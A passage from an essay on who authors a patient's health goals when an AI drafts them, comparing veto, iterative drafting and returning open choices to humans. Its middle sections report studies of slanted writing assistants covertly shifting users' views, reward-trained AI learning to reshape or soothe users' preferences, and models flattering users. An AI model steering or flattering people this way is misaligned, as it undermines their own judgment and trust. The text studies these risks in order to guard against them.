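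In practice, she would have to know what she wants and how to put it into the specification. People who start from a suggested number tend to adjust it too little, as the gamblers did when they priced their bets. If she moves only halfway from the AI's 10 to her own 5, she ends up at 7.5, which is better than 10 but still influenced by the AI's draft. It might help if she wrote a sentence or two about what matters to her before seeing the draft.

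Asking the AI for several proposals helps only if they differ in ways that matter to the patient. An AI with an ideal of 12 could offer 10, 11 and 12, and she would accept only the 10. Competition between AIs works better. Romer and Rosenthal contrast their official with two candidates for office, each of whom does best by offering what the median voter wants. If two companies' AIs competed for the patient's approval and knew her ideal, each could win by coming a little closer to 5 than the other. But if both had learned the same default from similar text, she would get the same proposal from both.

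A better fallback doesn't require the patient to know how to write a specification. If she refuses, she might keep her present tablets and see a doctor within two weeks, or start a treatment that she can stop without harm. The AI shouldn't control the fallback, since it could then make refusal unattractive. In the proposer model, the law sets the fallback.

However, no single fallback suits everyone. With the fallback at 4, a patient whose ideal is 8 will accept anything from 4 to 12, so an AI whose ideal is 12 can propose 12 and have it accepted. A patient whose ideal is 2 ends up at 4. A hospital that sets one fallback for all its patients therefore specifies health for some of them.

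The AI could also disclose the specifications it rejected. It might write, "I put walking first. If I had put length of life first, I would have recommended A, which would probably give you three more years with a painful hip." The patient could read that in a minute and learn what she is giving up. If disclosure like this raised E from 0.1 to 0.5, the AI's real authority would fall from 0.81 to 0.45.

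An AI with aims of its own might not want to tell her. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate helps his superior become informed only if he expects to gain more from her informed choice than from trying to get his own way. If e is 0.9, he would have to expect her choice to give him more than 90 percent of his best outcome. An AI with only a default has no such motive to hide anything, but it may never have considered an alternative, and it could have made up the list it gives her after the fact.

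Outside advice could partly make up for this. Lupia (1992) studies voters who don't know what the agenda setter wants but may have credible endorsements to guide them. A patients' group that had compared the major AI models could warn her that one of them tends to favor activity over length of life. She could then read its proposals with that in mind, even if she couldn't assess the medical details.

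Institutions can also move the veto earlier. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human oversight will work, and get public approval. If the justification had to state what the system counts as "safe" or "healthy," the public could reject the specification before the system was used, instead of relying on officials to notice its effects case by case.

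### Whether approval makes the end hers

If the patient accepts an option worth 10 only because the fallback is worth 0, she has shown that she finds it no worse than the fallback, but not that she endorses it. A veto alone therefore doesn't guarantee endorsement. Even enthusiastic approval is weak evidence, because people readily defend choices they never made. Her approval is stronger evidence if she turned down a decent fallback.

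If she later learns how the end came about, she may not mind that an AI wrote the draft, but she would probably object if a clinic had kept the fallback poor to get her to agree.

A veto's main strength is that it gives a person continuing control, provided that the veto lasts. A person can revoke Ferreira's mandate at any time, which suits diet, exercise and most tablets. A signature before a hip operation is different, because she can't usefully revoke it after the surgery. For decisions like that, she has only one chance to veto, so she should have enough time and information to use it.

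A veto does worst on the origin of the content. Approving an AI's draft can never pass the strict version of the origination test. It can pass the weaker version if the person seriously considers rejecting the draft, and she is much more likely to do so if she has a right to amend it and a fair list of alternatives.

The defender may reply that authority is what matters, and that the patient had it. This is a good reply when she already has a view, since she can use her authority to enforce it. It is less convincing when the choice is open. If the AI shows her only B and she can't think of an objection, the AI has made the choice, even though she could have said no.

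## Specifying the end in rounds with the AI

A patient who can only accept or reject a specification is stuck when she can't think of an objection. Iterative specification helps her by letting her and the AI settle the end over several rounds. In each round, the AI writes a draft or asks a question, and she corrects the draft or answers. The AI then revises the specification and shows what the new version would mean in practice, such as which treatment it favors and what an ordinary week would be like, so they both know this when the next round starts. They stop when neither proposes another change, or when the patient has to decide.

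Suppose the AI's first draft says, "Keep her able to walk to the shops for ten years, even if that shortens her life," and recommends treatment B. She answers that her daughter does the shopping, and that she dreads being unable to get upstairs to her own bed. The AI replaces the shops with the stairs and still recommends B, but it also describes her life after treatment A with a stairlift in the house. She had never thought of a stairlift and wouldn't mind one. It turns out she cared about sleeping in her own room, not about climbing the stairs. With the lift, she rates life after A at 0.7 instead of 0.6. That makes A worth 8.4 quality-adjusted years against 8.1 for B, so the AI now recommends A.

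She couldn't have put this in her first request, because she learned it from two drafts that misstated what she wanted. The main argument for working in rounds is that people often recognize what they want, or don't want, only when they see a concrete version of it. As in Dewey's account, the patient does the revising herself. Rounds also let her correct the AI's mistakes before anyone operates.

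### Discovery or persuasion

The patient at first dreaded losing the stairs, but was content to lose them after an AI showed her a stairlift. The rounds may have uncovered what she wanted all along, or the AI may have talked her into putting up with less. Asking her afterward won't settle which, because the rounds will have shaped her answer.

A simple model shows why the agreement doesn't settle it either. Suppose the patient now starts at 0 and the AI's draft at 10 on the scale used for the veto, where higher numbers favor mobility over length of life. In each round she moves a fraction *a* of the gap toward the draft, and the AI moves its draft a fraction *b* of the gap toward her. If *a* + *b* is more than 0 and no more than 1, the gap keeps shrinking and neither overshoots. Her share of the movement is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so they agree at 10*a*/(*a* + *b*).

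If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, they agree at 2.5. If both are 0.4, they agree at 5.

| | Patient and draft, *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.6 | Patient and draft, both 0.4 | Gap in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| After round 1 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 2.4 and 2.8 | 4.8 and 5.2 | 0.4 |
| After round 3 | 2.48 and 2.56 | 4.96 and 5.04 | 0.08 |

The last column is the same for both pairs, so how fast the patient and the AI came to agree doesn't alone show whether the patient moved a quarter of the way or half of it.

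More rounds don't necessarily protect her. If the AI never moves (*b* is 0), a patient who yields only 5 percent of the gap each round will be at about 4 after ten rounds and 6.4 after twenty. An AI that politely rewords the same idea every evening could wear her down this way, even though she was free to disagree every time.

The model doesn't include the reason she moves. She may have learned something about hips, or just got used to the draft. One way to find out is to run the rounds again from the other side, with a first draft at −10. If she is only drifting toward whatever she reads, she will now agree at −2.5 instead of 2.5. If she ends up near 2.5 both times, the drafts have probably helped her find an end she already had. She would remember the first run, though, so the test works better on a group of similar patients, half of whom start from each draft.

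### Experiments with slanted writing assistants

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran something close to this test on people's opinions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), using GPT-3, a model that is now very old. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw GPT-3's suggestions for continuing their text whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. For half of these people, the researchers had prompted GPT-3 to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad.

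People who wrote with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effects on opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If a random person who had used the favorable assistant were paired with a random person who had written alone, an effect of 0.22 means the first would hold the more favorable view about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no effect.

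Few people noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others that tried warning people, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those whose assistant favored the tests ended up nearly half a point more favorable to them, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments in a list had less effect. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words.

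In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who wrote with the assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they started made no measurable difference, and neither did telling others right after they finished. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the opinions may have drifted back later.

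A health AI would probably push less hard than these assistants, which the researchers had slanted on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they inserted a hidden instruction before each writer's latest sentence to keep it arguing for the intended view. In the model's terms, they held *b* close to 0. An ordinary assistant would give way more. But many of the participants already had opinions on the subjects they were writing about, and a patient facing an open choice has less basis for resisting the AI's suggestions.

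### Why the writers felt in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such shifts happen. They had 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then played each session back and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many had begun with their own memories and examples. Once suggestions appeared, they stopped asking themselves what they thought and asked whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen. One said that it took more effort to come up with something than to read it and decide. This difference in effort makes drafts useful to a patient who can't describe her health from scratch, but it is also why she can end up reacting to a draft before she has formed her own view.

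The writers agreed easily with the assistant's suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong." Several said they were in control because they could change the text later. They did change it, but often by adding their own experiences to a point the assistant had chosen, so the result sounded like them and was partly theirs.

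Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the final essay by 3.97. It still multiplied the odds by 1.65 when they counted only words that people typed themselves. So if 20 percent of people would mention loneliness without a suggestion, about 50 percent would mention it after seeing one, and about 29 percent would mention it in words they typed themselves.

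Writers also had some influence on the assistant, because it continued whatever they had just typed. Someone who had started a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. But the assistants were assigned at random, so the writers' own choice of subject can't explain why one group wrote noticeably more about addiction and bullying and the other more about global connections.

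Even a suggestion that people rejected could determine what they talked about. Two interviewees disagreed with the assistant and spent their next sentences arguing with it. The two-number model leaves this out, because in it the patient and the AI are already arguing on the right scale. If the first draft is about walking, the patient may win every argument about walking and never mention the choir.

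### When the AI can change what satisfies her

Rewarding an AI for satisfying people may be enough to make it steer them, even if nobody slants it on purpose. The usual assistance games assume that what the human wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its co-authors include Russell, who proposed that machines learn human preferences from behavior. In the paper's model, θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how she scores each thing the AI does. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world, so she may score the same action differently today and next month.

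The goal "satisfy her preferences" is incomplete until someone specifies which ones. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. If developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her about vegetables, in which case she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

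The same thing could happen to the hip patient. Suppose she starts out wanting quality-adjusted years, so her best option is B, worth 8.1. If the rounds could lead her to care only about how many years she lives, A would be worth 12 to her. An AI that maximized her satisfaction at the end, and counted a year the same as a quality-adjusted year, would try to change her preference in this way. She would be sincerely pleased with the result. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them, resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

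Scoring each moment by what she wants at that moment doesn't remove the problem. In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one scores -100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into someone who values each further one at 100, so the AI's total score is positive by the third.

If the AI served her preferences as they stood before the first round, it would go on serving them after she had changed her mind for good reasons, and might steer her back to them. It might also change her in order to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be unhappy.

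The paper considers several other objectives. An AI could follow the preferences the patient would have developed without it, or avoid changing her preferences at all, but either would rule out helping her learn that she doesn't mind a stairlift. It could also treat one set of preferences as correct, but someone would have to choose that set. An AI that plans only one step ahead can't learn persuasion that takes twenty rounds, but it can still learn clickbait, which earns a reward now and reduces trust later.

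The most cautious proposal lets an AI act only if every version of the person the AI could bring about would find the result at least as good as having no AI. Among the plans that pass this test, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. For the patient, what the AI may do depends on what happens if it does nothing.

| | If she wants years | If she wants quality-adjusted years |
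|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 12 | 7.2 |
| Treatment B | 9 | 8.1 |
| No AI, poor care (8 years at 0.5) | 8 | 4 |
| No AI, decent care (10 years at 0.78) | 10 | 7.8 |

Compared with poor care, both treatments pass, and neither is better for both versions of her, so the rule doesn't favor either one. Compared with decent care, A fails if she wants quality and B fails if she wants years, so the AI may recommend neither. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule will often permit only inaction. They doubt that any formula will settle which changes in a person are acceptable, though they note that people manage to help one another without one.

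Their deliberately simple examples assume the AI knows exactly how people's preferences change. They argued that training of this kind could also produce flattery, and there is newer evidence of that. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026 in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering answers more and often called them objective. In the two-number model, a flattering AI has a *b* close to 1, so the rounds end near 0, where the patient started. She learns nothing about stairlifts, keeps her original view, and may think an impartial adviser has confirmed it.

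### Friends and teachers

People shape each other's ends all the time. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a piano teacher's effect on a pupil who hates her first scales, then comes to love practicing, and nobody thinks the teacher wronged her. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story around the numbers in their model can make the influence look welcome. They mention teaching and therapy software, where changing the user may be the purpose. So the fact that the patient's end changes during the rounds can't be a decisive objection to iterative specification.

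The warnings in Williams-Ceci's experiment failed, so knowing an adviser's bias may do little to stop a person from adopting it. This weakens the argument that friends are safer because people know their friends' biases and can allow for them.

Friends do remember who the patient was before. Her sister can say, "You never cared about living to ninety until last month," and the patient has to answer that. A friend also usually has something to lose if the advice is bad, and has to face her afterward. An AI has no such stake, but it could keep a better record than any sister, if its developers built it to show her that record instead of only the latest draft of her goals.

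### The Habermas Machine

Groups can specify ends in rounds too. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI trained to mediate between people who disagree about social or political issues. The system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communication inspired it. The participants write down their opinions, and the AI drafts a statement for the group. They criticize the draft, and the AI revises it in response.

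The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated the AI's clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also tended to converge after the deliberation.

The people who live beside a railroad and the shippers who use it might go through the same steps to decide what "safe" means for chlorine trains. But here too, convergence wouldn't show who moved. Suppose five people stand at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 on some scale, and each moves 40 percent of the way toward the group statement. If the statement is at 5, they end up between 2 and 8, and their average stays at 5. If it is at 9, they end up between 3.6 and 9.6, and their average rises to 6.6. The range shrinks from 10 to 6 in both cases. To find out whether a mediator that brings people together also shifts the group's views in some direction, one has to check where the average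 went and whether other drafts would have moved it elsewhere.

According to The Living Library's summary of the research, the system's designers trained it to maximize the group's approval ratings. That training may lead it to produce statements that leave the end as vague as before. Nearly everyone would approve of "Chlorine should travel safely," for example, but the agency couldn't use it to decide whether to require thicker steel. The high ratings for clarity and informativeness are some evidence that this didn't happen much in the experiments, though a clearly written statement can still leave such questions open.

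Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* later called the findings statistically sound but argued that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Richardson hoped that people who heard one another out might come to share an end. But residents and shippers could both approve an AI's sentence about keeping the trains away from schools without listening to each other. They would agree on the rule but might have no shared reason to guide them in a new case, such as a hospital beside the track. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* adds that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models help with deliberation.

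### Writing first, rival drafts and waiting

The Habermas Machine has one plausible safeguard, which is that people write their opinions before any draft exists. If the patient first wrote a page about her health and the AI worked from that, its draft might start at 4 instead of 10. With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.6, they would then agree at 1 instead of 2.5. She would be as easy to move as before, but she would move less because the draft started closer to her own view. Her page would also mention the choir before the AI had said anything about walking.

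Bhat and colleagues similarly propose that writing tools hold back suggestions until the writer's direction is clear, but they haven't tested this. Williams-Ceci's second experiment gives some reason for doubt, because people's opinions still shifted even when they had stated them weeks earlier. But answering a survey and then forgetting it protects a writer less than having her own page beside the draft. Even if the page didn't keep her views from shifting, she could see afterward how far they had shifted.

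Rival drafts should help if they pull in different directions. The pulls of drafts at 10 and −10 cancel out, but with drafts at 10 and 8, the patient with *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.6 would end up at 2.25, hardly better off than with one draft. Asking two companies' models may produce similar drafts. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million writing requests, made by combining 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates drawn from real conversations. The models had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. The same may not be true of health, but it would be safer to ask one model for the best case for A and the best case for B than to ask two models what they think.

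Going slowly may help as well. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant shifted the written opinions of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among people who took four to six minutes, the shift was 0.20. Since people chose their own pace, the quick ones may have cared less. Waiting a month between the last round and the decision would let the patient write down her view again without looking at the draft. If she wrote something close to her original page, she would know that the agreement hadn't lasted. But her heart may not allow a month's wait, and even a lasting shift may not be one she would welcome.

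General warnings had no effect in the experiment that tested them. Williams-Ceci wonders whether an intervention has to appear alongside the suggestion. For the patient, the AI could add a note under each new draft: "At first you ruled out losing the stairs. You now accept it. I was the first to suggest the stairlift." This is at least more specific than telling her that the AI may be biased, and it would be easy to test.

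### How the result fares as her own end

Iteration makes the patient almost certain to endorse the result, so her endorsement is weaker evidence than it seems. After five rounds, she will have attached her own memories and reasons to sentences she didn't write. Bhat and colleagues point to research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are influenced more by arguments they have elaborated themselves than by arguments they hear from others.

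The history of the end is easier to judge than it was with a veto. A record of the drafts would show that the bedroom was her idea and the stairlift was the AI's. She probably wouldn't mind that, unless she found out that the clinic sells stairlifts. She couldn't learn from the record why the AI thought of the stairlift, but it would narrow down what she had to ask.

Working in rounds does best on continuing control. By the end, the patient has changed the specification several times and watched the recommendation change with it. When her eyesight fails, she will know which sentence to revise, but a patient who signed a finished plan may not. As with a veto, this helps less with a hip operation, because the operation ends the rounds.

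An AI's drafts fail the strict version of the origination test here too. The specification passes the weaker version if her corrections changed its substance, as the one about her bed did, but not if the AI only reworded it after each correction and kept recommending the same thing for the same reasons.

That leaves the patient who would settle at 2.5 after one first draft and at −2.5 after another, with equally good reasons each time. More rounds won't determine which is her end, because nothing she wants favors one over the other. She can still make either one hers by choosing it, but only if she knows the other exists, and a single series of drafts that ends in agreement gives her no reason to suspect that it does.

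## Leaving the open choices to humans

A third remedy is for the AI to write no draft when a choice is open. It finds the causal means, and it follows the patient's wants wherever they clearly favor one version of her health. Where they don't, it asks her before proposing an answer. It might write, "One treatment would probably give you 12 years with a hip that hurts on stairs. The other would give you 9 years of easy walking. Nothing you've told me favors either. Which do you want?" She then knows that there is a choice, which she might never learn from a series of drafts.

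### Chang's case for handing back hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes building AI that recognizes hard choices, meaning choices between options that are on a par. She doubts that any government could confine AI to giving advice, since algorithms already decide what news people read and who gets a mortgage. So she would let machines make choices for people, except hard ones. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) quotes her as writing that in these "a machine should halt its processing and await human input." She thinks that how the options compare is not enough, by itself, to justify tossing a coin.

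Chang wants people involved mainly because they can commit to an option when their reasons don't settle a choice. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, uses the example of choosing between law and philosophy. Committing to philosophy gives someone a reason to be a philosopher that she didn't have before. Similarly, if the patient commits to walking, treatment B may become the better one for her. On this view, even if an AI correctly predicted her commitment, she would have no new reason until she made the commitment herself.

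She could also drift into B, perhaps because its appointment is earlier. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives Chang's example of a woman who drifts into a relationship with Harry. He remains on a par with Tom and Dick, whereas committing to him would have made him the best person for her to spend her life with. Chang thinks what people do in hard choices also shapes what they value afterward. If the patient commits to walking, that may settle many later questions, such as what she eats, where she lives and which winter boots she buys.

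Chang holds that committing to an option can create a reason for it only when the options are on a par. In a passage Kozlovski quotes, she calls parity "the point at which we come into our own as self-governing agents." The patient could therefore create a reason to choose B over A by committing to B, but she couldn't justify treatment C, with its 8 poor years, in the same way, because C is plainly worse. A skeptic might still say that the patient has only changed what she wants. The remedy could still work in that case, because something in her would now favor B, and the AI wouldn't have put it there.

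The interviewer asked Chang whether it matters if AI goes wrong only in hard cases, where neither option is bad. She gave the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be good, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. The example is convincing for a lifetime of such choices, but less so for a single one.

Chang is now leading a publicly funded project to design AI along these lines, according to Oxford's Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

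### Asking without steering

An AI can also steer people with questions. Asking the patient "Do you really want to spend your last years unable to reach your own garden?" pushes her toward B. Koralus therefore judges an AI by whether it practices rhetoric or philosophy as Socrates did, not by whether it asks questions. Rhetoric tries to persuade people whether or not this helps them find the truth. A good question can lead someone to change her mind by her own judgment, no matter who thought of it.

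Koralus's goal is "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A judgment is in equilibrium if it would stay the same no matter which questions, from a suitable range, the person considered. In one of his examples, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a delivery service, and would probably order the same after thinking about it. If the app flashes a sign about what is most popular nearby, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, though he wouldn't stick with that choice if he gave it much thought.

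Koralus wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure the student has met the main views and questions and then helps her work out her own position. The student may never learn what the tutor thinks, and they can end up disagreeing without either having failed. However, Koralus says the tutor's own view guides which questions come up. If an AI's idea of health doesn't include singing, it may never ask a patient about her choir, and she may not think to mention it. He has no working system, but he outlines a design that would reduce this risk by letting users control their own AI systems and draw questions from communities they choose to join. The patient could then get some of her questions from a patients' group and others from doctors.

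Questioning can also help show whether a choice is open. If the patient still prefers B after questions about her granddaughter, her stairs and her work, the AI can act on that preference. If she could settle on either A or B and hold to it under the same questions, more questioning won't resolve the choice, and she has to commit to one herself.

### Recording in advance who decides

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, offer a more practical version. They work in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system has to do. They complain that teams bury decisions about an AI agent's authority in prompts and software settings. They want teams to write two documents in advance, one justifying the use of an agent at all and the other listing what the agent may do alone, what it may only propose, what it may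 never do, and when it must stop and return control to a person.

One of their examples is an agent that prepares patients to leave the hospital. It may read charts and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them, and it must never sign a discharge order. If its parts disagree, for instance about medication and insurance, a clinician settles the matter. If chart data are still missing after two hours, the agent stops. The team has to test all these limits again when it upgrades the underlying model.

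People can read such a document and object to it before the agent acts. But it sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can reverse them, not by whether they involve a judgment about what is good for the patient. In the middle group, the clinician sees the AI's draft before deciding, so she has only a veto. To fit the third remedy, the document would need another category for questions that the agent must put to a person before drafting anything.

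The document that justifies the agent also specifies an end. In the hospital example, the agent has to cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patient stays. This treats a good discharge as a prompt one with the right medication, but a patient who dreads going home to an empty house might judge it differently. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but haven't yet tried the documents on real systems.

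### Which choices are open?

All these proposals need someone, or some system, to distinguish open choices from the rest. Suppose a tablet lowers blood pressure equally well whether a patient takes it in the morning or the evening. A morning dose makes her need the toilet so often that she misses choir practice, and an evening dose wakes her twice a night. An AI that judges health only by blood pressure will treat the timing as a question of means and pick one. It can recognize a choice between singing and sleep only if it already treats them as things that might matter.

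Kozlovski explains that this is hard to avoid because one thing can be better than another only with respect to some "covering consideration," as sushi may be better than pizza with respect to taste. If the covering consideration is years lived, A is better than B and the choice isn't open, but if it is health in a wider sense, the choice may well be open. An AI therefore has to specify health to some extent before it can say whether the patient's wants leave the choice open.

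Wang argues that present AI agents can't identify hard choices. An agent that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or a tie. Another common method lists every option that no other option beats on all counts, but the list can include several options even when the choice is easy. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both make the list, because having the cake is better on one count, the pleasure of eating it. Chatbots can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang thinks Chang overlooks this, but regards it as predicting what people would say. Data on past choices don't help much either, because someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it, picked it at random, or talked herself into it.

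Wang sketches a possible solution, which nobody has yet shown to work in practice. The AI would contain several sets of weights, each a permissible way of trading one value against another, and would flag a choice as hard when they favored different options. The table applies this to the patient, using three ratings for a year of life after A. B scores 8.1 under all three.

| Ratings the designer allows | A's scores | Better treatment | Does the AI ask her? |
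|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 6.6, 7.2, 7.8 | B, B, B | No |
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 7.2, 7.8, 8.4 | B, B, A | Yes |

In the second row, adding a month to A wouldn't end the disagreement, so the method handles small improvements as it should. But whether the patient hears about the choice depends on whether the designer thinks 0.70 is a reasonable rating for life with a painful hip, which is a view about what health is. A cautious designer could allow a wide range of ratings, but that would mean more questions.

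### A plan with 200 decisions

Suppose a health plan involves 200 decisions, 20 of them open. If the AI misses a quarter of the open ones, it settles those 5 itself, and the patient answers 15 questions without knowing there should have been 20. The 5 probably won't be a random selection, because an AI is most likely to miss a choice when its training has left it with such a firm view that it doesn't consider alternatives.

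That is still much better than settling all 20. But the AI will also wrongly flag some of the other 180 decisions. If it flags 10 percent of them, the patient gets 18 needless questions on top of the 15. If the designer makes the AI more sensitive, so that it misses only 1 open choice but wrongly flags 30 percent of the other decisions, the patient gets 73 questions.

A second party could audit the decisions that the AI didn't flag. If there were no false alarms, there would be 185 of these, including the 5 open choices it missed. An auditor who checked a fifth of them would find one missed choice on average, but would have about a one in three chance of finding none. This is weak protection for one patient, but a hospital that audited decisions for a thousand patients could learn which kinds of choice its AI keeps missing. The auditor should probably be a person, or a group that includes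 patients, because another AI might miss the same choices. Auditors also need some idea of health to recognize an open choice, so they can't correct the AI's view of the end without bringing in their own.

Rules that flag whole classes of decision are easier for the AI to apply. A hospital might require it to consult the patient about anything that trades length of life against being able to walk, work or think clearly. The AI would then always bring her the choice between A and B. Patients who had already made their wishes plain would get an unnecessary question, but that is a minor drawback. A more serious problem is that the people who write the rules will include only the trade-offs they have thought of. If nobody on the committee thinks about singing, the AI may choose a drug that roughens the voice without consulting a patient who sings. But the hospital can publish its rules, which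 would let singers object to the omission.

The AI could also ask the patient only about choices that change the outcome a lot. This would save her time, but it requires a way to measure "a lot". Losing her singing voice might barely reduce her quality-adjusted life years and still be the worst thing that happened to her all year. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on its structure and the values involved, not on the stakes. This seems right as a way to tell whether a choice is open, but less convincing as a way to tell whether it is worth interrupting the patient for.

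Unlike Chang, Wang thinks it is fine to pick at random between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, though not when the choice is as grave as going to war or staying to care for one's mother. Picking at random could also keep small choices from adding up in one direction. If the AI tossed a coin for each of 100 small choices between a longer life and easier days, about half would go each way, whatever preference it had learned in training.

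### Patients who didn't want to decide

Some people ask an AI for help because they don't want to decide. A patient who spent ten minutes on each of 15 questions would need two and a half hours, and may be tired and frightened. Wang points out that a self-driving car would be pointless and dangerous if it handed every hard choice back to its driver, and suspects that the same is true of some health care. Koralus acknowledges that even making employees choose a pension option before they can continue may be somewhat coercive.

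One answer is to ask fewer and broader questions. If the patient says early on that she would generally trade time for ease, the AI can apply that to many of the 20 choices. She should also be able to say "You choose" or "Ask my daughter." Chang would call at least some of this drifting, and says that drifting into a choice "would be a shame," but she doesn't think people have to commit themselves. A patient who knows that a choice is open, and roughly what depends on it, makes an important decision when she chooses who will settle it. Insisting that she answer anyway would burden her in order to protect her authorship.

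"You choose" can become a habit, like accepting cookies on websites, and by the tenth question she may be saying it to everything. The AI should therefore ask about A and B first, while she still has some patience, and leave the timing of tablets until later.

### Which ends it suits

When the patient does answer, she has a better claim to have authored that part of her end than she would after a veto or several rounds of drafts. Her endorsement is better evidence, because she hasn't had to talk herself into an AI's answer. She can see how the choice came about, and would have reason to object only if the question was slanted or left something out. She chose between A and B herself, even though the AI found the treatments and worded the question. She can also change her choice later, at least until the surgery. But she took no part in the other decisions, so she may not notice when one of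 them becomes open. For example, the choice of a throat medicine might become open if she joined a choir.

The 5 missed choices do much worse because nobody noticed them. She might endorse them if she heard about them, but nobody can tell her about them, and she can't revise them on purpose.

The remedy therefore suits ends with a few large open choices that are easy to recognize and leave time to think, such as whether to have a hip operation or where to live in old age. It works poorly for diet or sleep, which involve a steady stream of small choices. For those, a lasting right to change the plan probably helps more than being asked in advance. The remedy also works poorly for someone who learns what she wants only by seeing a draft, as the patient did with the stairlift, though the AI could ask her first and then show her a draft.

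Leaving the open choices to humans suits some public ends well. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Sending livers farther gets them to sicker patients, but it costs more and the organs spend longer without a blood supply. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded deaths, differences between regions, distance traveled and how sick the recipients were. They could then rule out the policies that others beat on every measure and leave the choice among the rest to policymakers. Their measures limited what the policymakers could see, as a designer's ratings do for the patient, but anyone could read the list of measures and propose another.

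An agency could handle chlorine tank cars the same way. Before anyone drafted a rule, an AI would estimate costs, deaths and injuries, and officials would decide after a public hearing whether fear counts and how much to spend to prevent a death. The burden of deciding would fall on people who, unlike the patient, aren't ill and whose job is to make such decisions.
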